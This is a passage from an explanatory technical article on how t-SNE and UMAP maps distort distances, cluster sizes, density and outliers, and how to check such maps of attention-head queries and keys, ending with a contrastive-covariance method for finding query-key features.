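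Biologists have argued about how much these errors matter. *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (Chari and Pachter, 2023) compared t-SNE and UMAP maps with the original measurements of gene activity. Its measure of neighbour loss averaged above 0.7, which means that a cell kept fewer than about 14 of its 30 nearest neighbours. Part of this loss came from the PCA step that usually precedes t-SNE. Chari and Pachter also ranked cell types by their distance from each other, and the rankings on the map and in the data had a correlation of at most 0.4.

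Chari and Pachter trained a neural network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant, to show how arbitrary the shapes could be. By their measures, the elephant preserved distances between and within cell types about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did. They concluded that such maps are counterproductive for exploring data, and recommended doing calculations on the full vectors and designing plots for specific questions.

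Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant result but argued that it tested the wrong property. Chari and Pachter's comparison measured only distances, which t-SNE and UMAP aren't designed to preserve. Lause and colleagues added measures of neighbourhoods and clusters:

| Measure | t-SNE and UMAP | Elephant and two-dimensional PCA |
|---|---|---|
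| Cell type predicted correctly from neighbours on the map | Over 90% | Under 62% |
| Ten nearest neighbours preserved | Over 15%, under 40% | Under 5% |

t-SNE and UMAP also separated the cell types much more clearly. Since the original researchers had used clustering to define those types, the comparison might have favoured methods that produce clusters. Lause and colleagues therefore repeated it on simulated cells with known types and reached the same conclusions.

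Lause and colleagues' reply is convincing about clusters, because an arrangement that predicts cell type correctly over 90% of the time isn't as arbitrary as an elephant-shaped one. The two sides largely agree about distances. Lause and colleagues accept that two-dimensional maps distort distances and advise against using the maps for quantitative analysis. The remaining disagreement is about exploration, which they consider a good use of the maps as long as researchers check any idea against the full data.

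Lause and colleagues also disagree with Bergam and colleagues about how to interpret a clear gap between clusters. Lause and colleagues found much higher silhouette scores on the maps than in the original data. They see this as a possible benefit, because distances in many dimensions can obscure real cell types. Bergam and colleagues consider a large increase in the silhouette score an exaggeration. Both views are reasonable, because the extra separation helps readers find groups but misleads them about how different those groups are.

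If the neighbour figures also held for maps of queries and keys, only two to four of a point's ten nearest neighbours would be correct. The map could still show which kinds of query and key lie close together, but it would be unreliable about individual pairs.

### How researchers read the gaps

People still interpret the distances between clusters, despite years of warnings. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (Cashman, Keller and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business. The most common way to interpret a plot was to compare several clusters, which 46 of the papers (65%) did. One of these drew a conclusion from the distances between clusters of different biofuels.

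Cashman and colleagues call this kind of comparison error-prone and say that misinterpretation is common. However, the 65% includes papers that used PCA, where distances between clusters can be meaningful if the plotted components capture most of the variance, so it isn't an error rate. The review also excluded computer science, so it doesn't show how often researchers misread maps of language models.

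### A gap between queries and keys

None of these studies tested queries and keys, but the same reasoning applies to a joint map on which the queries form one cluster and the keys another. The separation is probably real, because direct measurements have found it in most heads. However, readers can learn very little about the head from the width of the gap on the map.

When 5,000 queries and 5,000 keys form two well-separated clouds, no affinities link the clouds at a perplexity of 30. If t-SNE uses Euclidean distances between the raw vectors, moving the whole key cloud farther away doesn't change any affinities. t-SNE therefore lays out the map from the same affinities whether the gap in 64 dimensions is just wide enough to separate the neighbourhoods or ten times as wide. Perplexity would have to be around 5,000 before each query's effective neighbours had to include keys.

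A wide gap on the map can also come from a small offset in the data. If the two Gaussian clouds with centres 6 apart were queries and keys, a query would typically be only 13% farther from a key than from another query, but the map would probably show them as separate clusters.

Comparing gaps across heads, layers or stages of training is risky because a wider gap in one head could come from a different starting layout or a different number of points.

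The arrangement of smaller groups across the gap is no more reliable. A clump of queries may sit directly opposite a clump of keys without matching them, because no affinity connects the two. PCA initialisation helps less than usual here. If the offset between queries and keys accounts for most of the variance, the first principal component runs from one cloud to the other, leaving only the second to arrange the points within both clouds.

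Mixing of queries and keys within the same small clusters is more informative than the gaps between clusters, because it suggests that some queries have keys among their near neighbours. But this mixing depends on how the researchers prepared the vectors, since translating the keys can bring two distant clusters together.

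## Cluster sizes, density and outliers

The size of a cluster on a t-SNE map depends mostly on how many points it contains and only a little on how spread out the original vectors are. t-SNE also pulls outliers inwards, so a vector far from all the others can end up at the edge of an ordinary cluster, or even inside one. On a map of queries and keys, a common word can therefore take up a lot of room even if its keys are nearly identical, and an attention sink can look like any other key.

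### Why the spread disappears

t-SNE fits a separate σ to every point, so that all points have the same effective number of neighbours. Suppose a point in a narrow cluster has neighbours at distances of 1, 2 and 3. With σ = 1, their affinities are 81%, 18% and 1%. In a cluster ten times as wide, the distances are 10, 20 and 30, the fitted σ is 10, and the affinities are again 81%, 18% and 1%.

t-SNE ignores the overall scale of the distances, which, as Narayan, Berger and Cho (2021), in *Assessing Single-Cell Transcriptomic Variability through Density-Preserving Data Visualization*, explain, erases differences in density. The same applies to a single cluster if no affinities link it to the rest of the map. If one cluster is an enlarged copy of another, t-SNE has exactly the same information about both, and its objective gives no reason to draw one larger.

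*How to Use t-SNE Effectively* shows the effect with two Gaussian clusters, one ten times as dispersed as the other, which t-SNE plots at about the same size. The original data were already two-dimensional, so the distortion came from t-SNE itself rather than from reducing the number of dimensions.

In another of its examples, two groups of 75 points in 50 dimensions had the same centre, but one was 50 times tighter. At a perplexity of 30, the map correctly placed the tight group inside the other but greatly exaggerated its size. At a perplexity of 50, the outer group became a circle, which a reader could mistake for a one-dimensional structure. A joint map of queries and keys could produce the same arrangement, because key translation shifts the keys so that their mean matches the mean query. If the keys are much tighter than the queries, t-SNE would probably exaggerate the size of their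 cluster too.

t-SNE can preserve some information about density within a connected region. Points in the core of a cluster are neighbours of more points than those on its fringe, so they have more total affinity and t-SNE tends to hold them closer together. Kazanskii (2026), in *DR-SNE*, measured the rank correlation between the density around each point in the data and on the t-SNE map. It was 0.80 for a small set of handwritten digits, 0.49 for pictures of clothing and 0.36 for blood cells, but about zero for MNIST, a larger set of digits. For three artificial clusters with equal numbers of points but different spreads, it was 0.20. These results may overstate how well t-SNE preserves density, because Kazanskii chose its settings to preserve differences in local spacing as well as possible without losing too many neighbours.

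t-SNE can even reverse differences in density. *t-viSNE* (2020), which presents a tool for inspecting t-SNE maps, gives an example in which the map spread out the densest neighbourhoods in the data and made some of the sparsest the most compact.

### What drawn size follows

Since the map has a single scale and every point has the same effective number of neighbours, the map fits best when dots are about equally far from their neighbours everywhere. Each dot then takes up a similar amount of room, so a cluster with four times as many points covers about four times the area. This is a rough argument, but experiments support it.

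Narayan and colleagues found that the apparent size of a cluster "largely reflects the number of points" in it. In data from lung cancer patients, 2,861 neutrophils (a type of immune cell) from tumours took up much less space than 9,217 from blood, although the two groups varied by similar amounts. In genetic data from the UK Biobank, where 94% of participants identify as white, the clusters of Asian and Black participants were barely visible. MNIST has similar numbers of each handwritten digit, and t-SNE drew ten clusters of about the same size, although 1s vary much less than the other digits.

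In *ScaleMAP*, Poorna and Cicerone (2026) tested separately how a cluster's number of points and its spread affect its size in a UMAP plot. They made three X-shaped clusters of equal extent with increasing numbers of points, and three round clusters with equal numbers of points and increasing spread. UMAP drew the X-shaped clusters at sizes proportional to their numbers of points, and the round clusters all at the same size.

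A cluster with more points isn't guaranteed to be drawn larger, and the link can fail for very uniform clusters. In *t-SNE, Forceful Colorings and Mean Field Limits*, Zhang and Steinerberger (2021) modelled a single cluster of n points, each with k neighbours chosen at random. They predict that t-SNE draws it as a thin ring whose diameter is proportional to (kn)^(−¼), so with k fixed, 16 times as many points would halve the diameter. Most real clusters, unlike this one, contain smaller neighbourhoods that t-SNE can spread out.

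The method and its settings also affect how dense clusters look. De Bodt and colleagues explain that UMAP produces more compact clusters than t-SNE because it uses stronger attraction. Chari and Pachter compared groups of cells across experimental conditions on shared maps. The same groups could look equally dense in both conditions or clearly different, depending on the number of neighbours used.

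### Restoring density

Narayan and colleagues developed two methods that put density back, den-SNE (based on t-SNE) and densMAP (based on UMAP). Both start from a local radius for each point, which is the average squared distance to its neighbours, weighted by affinity:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ|xᵢ − xⱼ|² / Σⱼ pᵢⱼ.

They compute a similar radius on the map from the positions of the dots and the map affinities. den-SNE then minimises

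C − λ · corr(log R in the data, log R on the map),

where C is the usual t-SNE objective and λ sets how much density counts. The new term rewards maps on which points with a large local radius in the data also have a large one on the map. den-SNE adds this term only partway through the run, once ordinary t-SNE has begun to arrange the neighbourhoods.

The improvement was large. The table shows the squared correlation (R²) between the logarithms of the local radii in the data and on the map:

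| Dataset | t-SNE | den-SNE |
|---|---|---|
| Immune cells from lung cancer patients | 0.004 | 0.650 |
| Blood cells | 0.052 | 0.704 |
| Cells from roundworm embryos | 0.000 | 0.619 |

On the new maps, the cluster of handwritten 1s shrank and the smaller ethnic groups in the UK Biobank took up more space. densMAP also showed that one type of monocyte, a white blood cell, varied more than another. Narayan and colleagues confirmed this in two other datasets by comparing local radii in the original space, without a map.

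Even den-SNE doesn't draw clusters to scale. A correlation is unaffected by multiplying the logarithms by a positive constant, so a cluster with ten times the spread of another could appear only three times as wide without any penalty. Kazanskii's three artificial clusters of equal number illustrate the problem:

| Measure | t-SNE | den-SNE | densMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness (1 means no false neighbours) | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.953 |
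| Rank correlation of density | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Correlation of the logarithms of local concentration | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.98 |

By these measures, den-SNE ranked the points well by density but reproduced the size of the differences poorly. Kazanskii's method, DR-SNE, directly penalises errors in the relative sizes. On blood cells, a small weight on this penalty raised trustworthiness from 0.910 to 0.925, but a weight 100 times larger lowered it to 0.805 and nearly eliminated the separation between clusters.

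Researchers disagree about how much accuracy the density term costs. Narayan and colleagues report that their methods largely matched or improved on the originals in separating clusters and preserving distances, while taking about 30% longer for den-SNE and 20% longer for densMAP on their largest dataset. Poorna and Cicerone looked at individual neighbours instead, and found that densMAP moved many points away from where they belonged. They tested it on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, along with their own alternative, ScaleMAP, which divides distances on the map by the local radii of the two points:

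| Measure | UMAP | densMAP | ScaleMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density preserved (R²) | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| 15 nearest neighbours kept | 13.3% | 7.0% | 14.3% |
| Points with none of their 100 map neighbours correct | 0.11% | 3.48% | 0.19% |

Poorna and Cicerone were promoting a competing method, but their measurements are relevant to maps of attention, where individual neighbours matter. Those measurements apply to densMAP, however. In Kazanskii's comparisons, den-SNE usually scored only slightly lower than t-SNE on trustworthiness. On the same clothing pictures, den-SNE scored 0.961 and t-SNE scored 0.973.

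### Outliers move inwards

Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE can't show one point as extremely far from all the others. They measure isolation with an outlier number, which is the width of the widest empty strip separating the point from the rest, divided by the diameter of the rest, or by 1 if the diameter is smaller than 1. An outlier number of 10 means that the gap is at least ten times as wide as the diameter of the other points.

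Their Theorem 9 bounds the outlier number of every layout at which gradient descent can come to rest, for any data and any perplexity. The bound is about 3.27, plus a small amount that vanishes as the number of points grows. A vector 1,000 diameters from the others can therefore appear at most about 3.3 diameters away on the map.

The proof relies on the fact that an outlier's affinities in the data add up to at least 1/(2n), where n is the number of points, however far away it is, while its total affinity on the map keeps falling as it moves away. If one dot on a map of 10,000 is ten diameters from the rest, its affinities add up to at least 50 millionths in the data but only about 1 millionth on the map. Attraction is then roughly 50 times as strong as repulsion, and the dot moves inwards.

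In practice, outliers end up much closer to the other points than the theorem requires. Bergam and colleagues rarely saw an outlier number above 0.2 on a t-SNE map, and some outliers landed among the other points. PCA roughly preserved the outlier number. UMAP also hid outliers, and tended to put them deep inside clusters, whereas t-SNE often left them at the edge.

They also compared the methods on a sample of 5,050 financial records with 30 features each, of which 50 were fraudulent. PCA kept most of the fraudulent records apart from the rest, but t-SNE mixed them in. All 50 counted as outliers in the original data because a flat boundary could separate each one from the legitimate records. This criterion is easy to meet in 30 dimensions, and many legitimate records may meet it too. The comparison still shows that t-SNE can hide a difference that a linear projection reveals.

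### Why central points do more damage

An extreme outlier can fail to stand out in a t-SNE map and leave the rest of the map undisturbed, but a point in the middle of the data can ruin it. Bergam and colleagues ruined a map by adding a point at the mean of two clusters in 2,000 dimensions. If each coordinate has a variance of 1, and ignoring the gap between the clusters, each of the 400 original points is about 45 from the mean and about 61 from the nearest other original point, so the added point is the nearest neighbour of every original point.

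The distortion is greatest at low perplexity. At a perplexity of 1, each point's affinity is entirely with its nearest neighbour. Bergam and colleagues prove that adding a central point can then make two datasets indistinguishable to t-SNE, even if one has no clusters and the other has two with a silhouette score of 0.42.

A far outlier, by contrast, has its nearest neighbours in the main body of points but is a near neighbour of hardly any of them, so adding it barely changes their affinities to each other. In the experiment on news articles, adding 220 central points could halve the silhouette score. Bergam and colleagues made each of these points by averaging 10 random articles with the centre of one of two broad clusters. Adding 1,100 outliers instead, about half as many as there were articles, did not degrade the clusters.

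A single central key should distort the map less in an attention head with 64 coordinates. If 5,000 keys came from one Gaussian with a variance of 1 in each coordinate, a typical key would be at a distance of 8 from the mean and about 8.3 from its nearest neighbour. A key at the mean would be only slightly closer to a typical key than many others are, so at a perplexity of 30 each key's affinity would be spread across the central key and those others.

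### Sizes and sinks on a query–key map

None of these experiments used queries or keys, so the following points are inferences from how t-SNE works.

A compact group of 100 keys on a map could come from 100 nearly identical vectors or from 100 widely scattered ones, as long as they are each other's nearest neighbours. The group's area therefore doesn't show how precisely the head distinguishes those tokens.

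Frequent tokens should take up more area on a t-SNE map. Suppose a head's keys group by word, and a sample of 5,000 keys contains "the" 300 times and "capybara" 3 times. The keys for "the" would cover very roughly 100 times as much of the map as the keys for "capybara", even if they vary less. Adding more sentences about capybaras to the sample would enlarge the "capybara" region without any change to the head.

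den-SNE could help compare the spread of different groups of keys, but not the spread of keys with that of queries. Query-key scaling changes the relative width of the two clouds without affecting attention. With raw vectors, a den-SNE map could show this arbitrary difference as if it were a property of the head.

Attention sinks may look very different depending on how many texts the map includes. A map of one text has only one first key. Even if that key lies far from all the others and receives most of the attention, t-SNE still assigns it about 30 effective neighbours among the ordinary keys, so it would probably appear at the edge of a cluster. If the key stands out only because it is short, dividing all vectors by their lengths removes the difference before t-SNE runs.

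A map that pools 200 sentences has 200 first keys. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* found that sink keys are nearly the same for every input, so each would have plenty of other sinks as neighbours. The sinks would then have no affinities to ordinary keys and could form a separate island. The island's area would reflect the number of sentences, not how much attention the sinks receive. With 20 sentences, each sink would have only 19 other sinks as neighbours, too few for a perplexity of 30, and t-SNE would again link the sinks to ordinary keys.

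The island could also shrink to a single dot. In a left-to-right model that starts every text with the same marker, the marker can attend only to itself, so its key is identical in all 200 texts. If t-SNE starts from a PCA layout, identical keys begin in the same place, and dots at zero distance exert no force on each other. The 200 keys could therefore stay together and look like one stray point.

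## How to check a map, and what to use instead

Researchers who have a query–key map and the vectors behind it can check one against the other, usually with a few lines of code. Five checks are worth running:

1. Measure how many near neighbours the map keeps.
2. Measure whether the keys closest to each query on the map are the ones it attends to.
3. Redraw the map with other seeds, perplexities and starting layouts.
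4. Draw a control map from scrambled vectors.
5. Test any interesting cluster in the original space.

### Counting the neighbours that survive

The simplest measure is the share of each vector's k nearest neighbours that are still among its k nearest dots on the map. It counts a near miss and a gross error alike. Two standard measures weigh errors by their size. As *Efficient visualization of chemical space* explains, trustworthiness penalises false neighbours that the map introduces, and continuity penalises the complementary error, true neighbours that it loses. *Novel Online Dimensionality Reduction Method* gives the formula for trustworthiness with n points as

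T = 1 − 2/(nk(2n − 3k − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ (rᵢⱼ − k).

The inner sum runs over the false neighbours j of point i, and rᵢⱼ is the rank of j by distance from i in the original space, where the nearest point has rank 1. Continuity has the same formula, but the inner sum runs over the lost neighbours and uses their ranks on the map. A map with no false or lost neighbours scores 1 on both measures.

Take six points on a line, of which one, C, lands in the wrong group:

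| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original position | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 11 | 13 |
| Position on the map | 0 | 1 | 9.4 | 10 | 11 | 13 |

With k = 2, C has two false neighbours on the map, D and E. Their original ranks were 3 and 4, so their penalties are 1 and 2. D and E each gain C as a false neighbour, with a penalty of 1. The penalties total 5, so trustworthiness is 1 − (2/60) × 5 = 0.83. The penalties for lost neighbours total 7, so continuity is 1 − (2/60) × 7 = 0.77. The map keeps 8 of the 12 original neighbours, or 67%.

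On large maps, trustworthiness can be very high even when the neighbours are wrong. Suppose a map has 10,000 points, and the ten nearest dots to each point are all false neighbours whose true rank averages 110. Trustworthiness is still 0.99, because a rank of 110 out of 10,000 counts as a small error. The share of true neighbours kept is zero, so it should be reported beside the other two scores.

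None of these measures can detect exaggerated gaps, because they use only the order of the neighbours. Bergam and colleagues built weakly clustered impostor datasets that keep that order, so maps of these datasets score exactly as well as maps of the real data.

### Finding out where an error arose

When a map fails to show a group, either the affinities missed it or the layout failed to draw it. Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, separate the two by checking the affinities before t-SNE draws anything. Their measures need a label for every point:

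- Precision is the share of a point's affinity that goes to points with the same label.
- Strict recall is the share of the other points with that label to which the point has a direct link.
- Lenient recall is a/(a + b), where a is the number of direct links to points with the same label, and b is the number of points with that label that the point can't reach even through a chain of such links.

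For t-SNE, they count as links only the strongest affinities that together make up 90% of the total. They tried the measures on three well-separated clusters of 50 points each:

| Perplexity | Precision | Lenient recall | Strict recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | Very low | Very low |
| 37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 68 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 149 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

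At a perplexity of 2, the affinities never link different clusters, but they break each cluster into fragments, and the map shows many small clumps. At a perplexity of 149, precision is close to the 0.33 that random labels would give.

Comparing the affinities with the finished map can expose errors in the layout. A UMAP plot of 19,029 nerve fibres from a brain seemed to split one class into two pieces, with another class between them. The class had very high lenient recall, so the affinities connected it as a single group. In a second run with the same settings, the class appeared in one piece.

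The same measure could be useful for a joint map if the labels are "query" and "key". A query with 70% of its affinity to other queries and 30% to keys has a precision of 0.7. If the average precision is close to 1, there is almost no affinity between queries and keys, and the map can't show which keys match which queries. The average would be about 0.5 if equal numbers of queries and keys were thoroughly mixed. Low precision is a good sign here, whereas van der Hoorn and colleagues usually want high precision.

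### Checking the map against attention

A map can keep most neighbours and still show little about attention, since most of those neighbours may be queries near other queries or keys near other keys. A more direct test is to compare the map with the attention weights, though this is a proposal here and not an established measure. For each query, the test measures what share of the m keys with the largest attention weights are also among the m keys closest to the query on the map, counting only keys that the query can attend to.

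For example, one query might have five available keys:

| Key | Attention weight | Distance on the map |
|---|---|---|
| k₁ | 50% | 1.2 |
| k₂ | 25% | 4.0 |
| k₃ | 15% | 0.8 |
| k₄ | 7% | 5.1 |
| k₅ | 3% | 2.5 |

With m = 2, the most-attended keys are k₁ and k₂, and the closest on the map are k₃ and k₁. Only k₁ is in both pairs, so the map scores 50%, compared with an average of 40% for keys chosen at random. It also helps to add up the attention that the closest keys receive. Here k₃ and k₁ get 65%, while k₁ and k₂ get 75%.

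The random baseline depends on how many keys are available to each query, so queries near the start of a text should have their own baseline or be excluded. If the head has an attention sink, the test should be run with and without it, because a single key that tops every query's list can dominate the average.

Running the test on the prepared 64-dimensional vectors as well shows where the errors come from. If the closest keys in 64 dimensions include 80% of the most-attended ones, but the closest on the map include only 30%, the projection causes most of the errors. If the figures are 35% and 30%, most of the errors arose earlier, when distance replaced the dot product, and changing the t-SNE settings won't help much.

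This version of the test is lenient because it ignores keys from other texts, which a reader also sees on the map. A stricter version would check whether the most-attended keys are among the closest to the query out of all the keys on the map.

### Changing the seed, perplexity and start

A pattern that appears in only one t-SNE run isn't worth interpreting. A reasonable minimum is a PCA initialisation, several random initialisations, and three or four perplexities, including one near 1% of the number of points.

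Comparing the runs by eye is unreliable. *Instability of LLM text embeddings for unsupervised dimension reduction of tabular data* points out that two equivalent maps can have very different coordinates if one is shifted, rotated or mirrored. One of its measures, Procrustes similarity, corrects for these differences. But t-SNE can also make whole groups swap places, which rotation can't undo, so it is better to compare which dots are neighbours in each run.

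Agreement between runs still doesn't prove that a map is accurate, since every run may repeat the same distortion. Two recent tools look for individual points in unreliable positions. One is scDEED, which Xia, Lee and Li (2024) introduced in *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings*. For each point, it makes two lists of map distances. The first covers the point's nearest neighbours on the map, from nearest to farthest. The second covers its nearest neighbours in the original data, ordered by their distance there. The correlation between the lists is the point's reliability score.

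Suppose a point's three nearest dots on the map are at distances of 1, 2 and 3. If its three true neighbours are at 1, 2 and 4 on the map, the score is 0.98. If they are at 9, 2 and 4, because the map places the closest true neighbour far away, the score is −0.69. By default, scDEED uses half of all the points as neighbours.

To find out what scores would arise by chance, scDEED shuffles the data and repeats the process. It labels a point dubious if its score is in the bottom 5% of the chance scores or below, and trustworthy if it is in the top 5% or above. Xia and colleagues applied this to 24,985 cells from *Hydra*, a small freshwater animal:

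| Perplexity | Dubious | Trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| 40, used in the original study | 4.77% | 92.84% |
| 230, chosen with scDEED | 0.51% | 99.1% |

At a perplexity of 40, one type of neuron appeared as two clusters, and scDEED marked the points in one of them as dubious. The two clusters had almost indistinguishable gene activity, and they merged at a perplexity of 230. This shows that scDEED can find false splits. However, "trustworthy" only means that a point's placement scored better than nearly all random placements. Because each score covers half the data, it is also a weak check on a point's ten nearest neighbours, which matter more for attention.

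Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, calculate the best position for a dot if its vector changed slightly and the other dots stayed in place. Ideally, a small change would move the dot a small distance, but in t-SNE the dot can jump. They use a perturbation score to find jumps that make clusters look more separate than they are, and a singularity score to find jumps that create small false clusters. To reduce the false clusters, they recommend raising the perplexity until the singularity scores stop falling sharply.

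If a query matches two groups of keys equally well, t-SNE may place its dot inside one group, which hides its link to the other. De Bodt and colleagues describe a similar effect in maps of human genotypes, where a child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one cluster instead of between two.

A single perplexity may not suit every group. For the nerve fibres, van der Hoorn and colleagues' method gave a perplexity of 606, far above the common default of 30. One class still wasn't fully connected at 606 and needed 1,331, but that value brought other classes closer together.

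### Drawing a control map

A control map shows what t-SNE produces when the structure of interest is missing. scDEED makes its control by shuffling each gene's values separately across cells. The same can be done for an attention head by shuffling each of the 64 coordinates separately across the queries, and then across the keys. Both clouds keep their means and the spread of each coordinate, but the coordinates no longer vary together. Clumps or spirals in the original map are weak evidence about the head if the control map has them too at the same settings. A gap between queries and keys should remain after shuffling, because it comes mainly from the difference in their means.

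The result of shuffling depends on the coordinate system. Suppose the keys form two clusters that differ only in the first coordinate. Each key still has a high or low first coordinate after shuffling, so the two clusters survive. If we first rotate the keys by 45° in the plane of the first two coordinates, the clusters differ in both, and shuffling produces four clusters instead of two. Since a head's coordinates are largely arbitrary, a safer control is to draw random vectors from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the real keys. A Gaussian has no separate clusters in any coordinate system.

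The attention test needs its own control, such as giving each query the most-attended keys of a nearby query in the same text. If the map does almost as well on these swapped lists, it shows which keys get a lot of attention in general, not which query matches which key.

### Testing a cluster in the original space

Testing a group on the same vectors that were used to find it on a map is circular. It is better to find the group using half of the texts and test it on the other half, for instance by assigning each new vector to the group with the nearest mean.

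Training a classifier to tell two groups apart isn't enough to show that they are distinct clusters, because a flat boundary can also perfectly separate two halves of a single round cloud. The space between distinct clusters should be emptier than the clusters themselves.

Lin and Fukuyama use DRtool to test whether two groups are separate clusters or halves of one. They build a minimum spanning tree, which joins all the points with the shortest total length of line, and count how often it crosses from one group to the other. There should be many crossings if the groups are halves of one cluster and few if they are separate. They estimate the expected number by simulating points spread evenly through a single box, at a density based on the sparser group.

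They tried it on 1,500 images of handwritten digits:

| Groups | Crossings | Expected for one cluster | Actual relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright and slanted 1s | 7 | 11.0 | Same digit |
| 5s and 8s | 14 | 12.0 | Different digits |
| Two groups of 6s | 16 | 16.4 | Same digit |

The test rarely finds separation where there is none. In simulations without a gap, it never found one in 5, 10 or 20 dimensions, and found one in a single run out of 100 in both 50 and 100 dimensions. But it can easily miss real separation in small samples. It missed the separation between 5s and 8s with 553 images of 3s, 5s and 8s, but separated all three pairs with 1,000. In data on immune cells, it gave a p-value of 0.87 for two real subgroups with 242 cells, and found them only after Lin and Fukuyama took a much larger sample. A negative result for a clump of 50 keys would therefore mean very little.

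For keys, the test is also worth running on their scores with a fixed set of queries, because those scores don't depend on how training scaled the head.

### What other plots keep

| Method | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| t-SNE | Many near neighbours | Distances, spread, outliers and the values of cosines |
| UMAP | Many near neighbours, in tighter clusters | Much the same as t-SNE |
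| PCA | Positions along the directions of greatest variance | Everything along the other directions |
| Histogram of cosines or dot products | Exact values | Which tokens the values belong to |
| Attention matrix | Exact weights for one text | Patterns across texts, and the reason for a match |

De Bodt and colleagues compared six projection methods on four datasets. t-SNE kept local structure best in all four, while PCA and multidimensional scaling, which is designed to preserve all distances, kept global structure best. The share of variance shown in a PCA plot depends heavily on the data. The first two components held nearly half in two cell datasets, but only 6.6% for Wikipedia paragraphs and 5.8% for human genotypes. Every PCA plot should include this percentage.

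Switching to UMAP doesn't avoid t-SNE's problems. Bergam and colleagues found that UMAP maps of their real and impostor cells also looked alike, apart from the positions of the clusters. Tiny changes to 200 equally spaced points also altered UMAP's maps drastically. A single point added at the centre of the data affected UMAP less than t-SNE, but several such points could still change the shapes of UMAP's clusters.

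Singular value decomposition (SVD) is better than PCA for showing the scores themselves. SVD splits a matrix into pairs of directions, ordered by importance. Applying it to the table of dot products between queries and keys gives every query and key two coordinates, and no other choice of two coordinates reproduces the table with a smaller squared error. Readers have to compare dot products rather than distances in this plot, but the approximated scores are the same for every equivalent version of the head. Subtracting each query's average score before applying SVD also removes the effect of key translation.

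A histogram of cosines avoids projection. Plotting separate curves for query–query, key–key and query–key pairs shows how far apart the query and key clouds are. But a histogram of all pairs can hide the few that matter. If each query matches one key in a thousand, the matching pairs make up only 0.1% of the query–key curve, so the highest score for each query needs a separate curve.

Averaging attention matrices over many texts can recover general patterns, but only those that the researcher already thought to look for.

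### Finding the feature behind a match

None of these plots shows why a query matches a key. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) addresses that question directly. Two of its four authors, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, also worked on AttentionViz.

The researcher first chooses a feature, such as whether a word belongs to the category that the query asks for. Each query is then paired with keys that match it on the feature and with keys that don't, while everything else stays as similar as possible. For each set of pairs, the method averages the matrix qkᵀ, whose entry in row a and column b is coordinate a of the query times coordinate b of the key. The contrastive covariance is the difference:

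ΔC = average of qkᵀ over matching pairs − average of qkᵀ over non-matching pairs.

A two-coordinate example shows what the subtraction does. Let q = (z, 3) and k = (z′, −2), where z and z′ are each 1 or −1 equally often. The first coordinate carries the feature, and the second keeps the two clouds apart. In matching pairs z′ = z, and in non-matching pairs z′ = −z:

| Average product | Matching pairs | Non-matching pairs | Difference |
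|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinates | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Second coordinates | −6 | −6 | 0 |
| Mixed coordinates | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The offset between the clouds is the largest number in both averages, but it cancels in ΔC, leaving only the feature. In general, adding the same vector to every key doesn't change ΔC, as long as both sets use the same queries. The method therefore doesn't need the key translation that a joint t-SNE map depends on.

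An SVD of ΔC then gives the directions that carry the feature, one set for queries and one for keys. Lee and colleagues estimate the feature's rank, the number of directions it uses, by counting the singular values needed to reach 99% of the sum of their squares. In the example, the rank is one.

Finally, they test the directions by changing the keys. If the columns of V are the key directions, they replace a key k with

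k + VVᵀ(k′ − k),

where k′ is another token's key, and change k′ in the opposite way. This swaps the two keys' coordinates along the feature and leaves the rest alone. If the head really uses those directions, attention should move from one token to the other.

### Results with known features

Lee and colleagues first tried the method on single attention heads they had trained on an artificial task. Each input had 16 vectors, each with two hidden features and one of ten labels. Another vector encoded the same two features as one of the 16, but in a different way. The head had to attend to the matching vector and report its label. Most heads reached 99% accuracy, though heads with 8 coordinates reached only about 85% when the features were continuous.

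The method recovered the correct rank of both features as long as the head had enough coordinates for them. One feature consisted of three independent plus-or-minus signs, whose eight combinations correspond to the corners of a cube. When the queries and keys were projected onto the directions for that feature, a PCA plot showed the cube, with matching queries and keys in the same corners.

In 51,200 test cases, swapping the coordinates for both features moved all the attention to the new target. Swapping coordinates along random directions had much less effect, except when the two features together filled nearly the whole head, because then the random swap also replaces almost the entire key.

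### Results in Llama and Qwen

Lee and colleagues studied heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that pick items of a requested category out of a list. They used 2,000 prompts and five categories: fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries. Each category had rank 1, so the five together gave a five-dimensional space in a head with 128 coordinates. In a PCA plot of that space, the first component separated queries from keys. The second and third components arranged both by category in matching patterns.

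The rank of 1 is expected if all the queries for fruit are nearly identical. ΔC is then approximately their mean multiplied by the difference between the mean fruit key and the mean of the other keys, and such a product always has rank 1, however complicated the category is. The interventions are better evidence than the rank, because swapping the five coordinates moved attention from one category to another far more effectively than swapping five random ones. It didn't move all the attention, so these heads also use features that the method didn't capture.

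The other experiment used prompts that put nine objects in labelled boxes and then asked for one of them, such as "Which box is the jam in?" A model can find the answer by order (jam came second, so choose the second box) or by the word "jam" itself. Lee and colleagues looked for both features in nine heads that often attended to the correct box:

| Feature | Usual rank | Effect of swapping it |
|---|---|---|
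| Order | 2 or 3 | Moves some attention |
| Word | 9 or 10 | Moves some attention |
| Both | | Moves most attention |

Random directions had a negligible effect. PCA of the untreated queries and keys also revealed the order feature in its first few components, but it didn't show how many dimensions the feature used or where to find the word feature.

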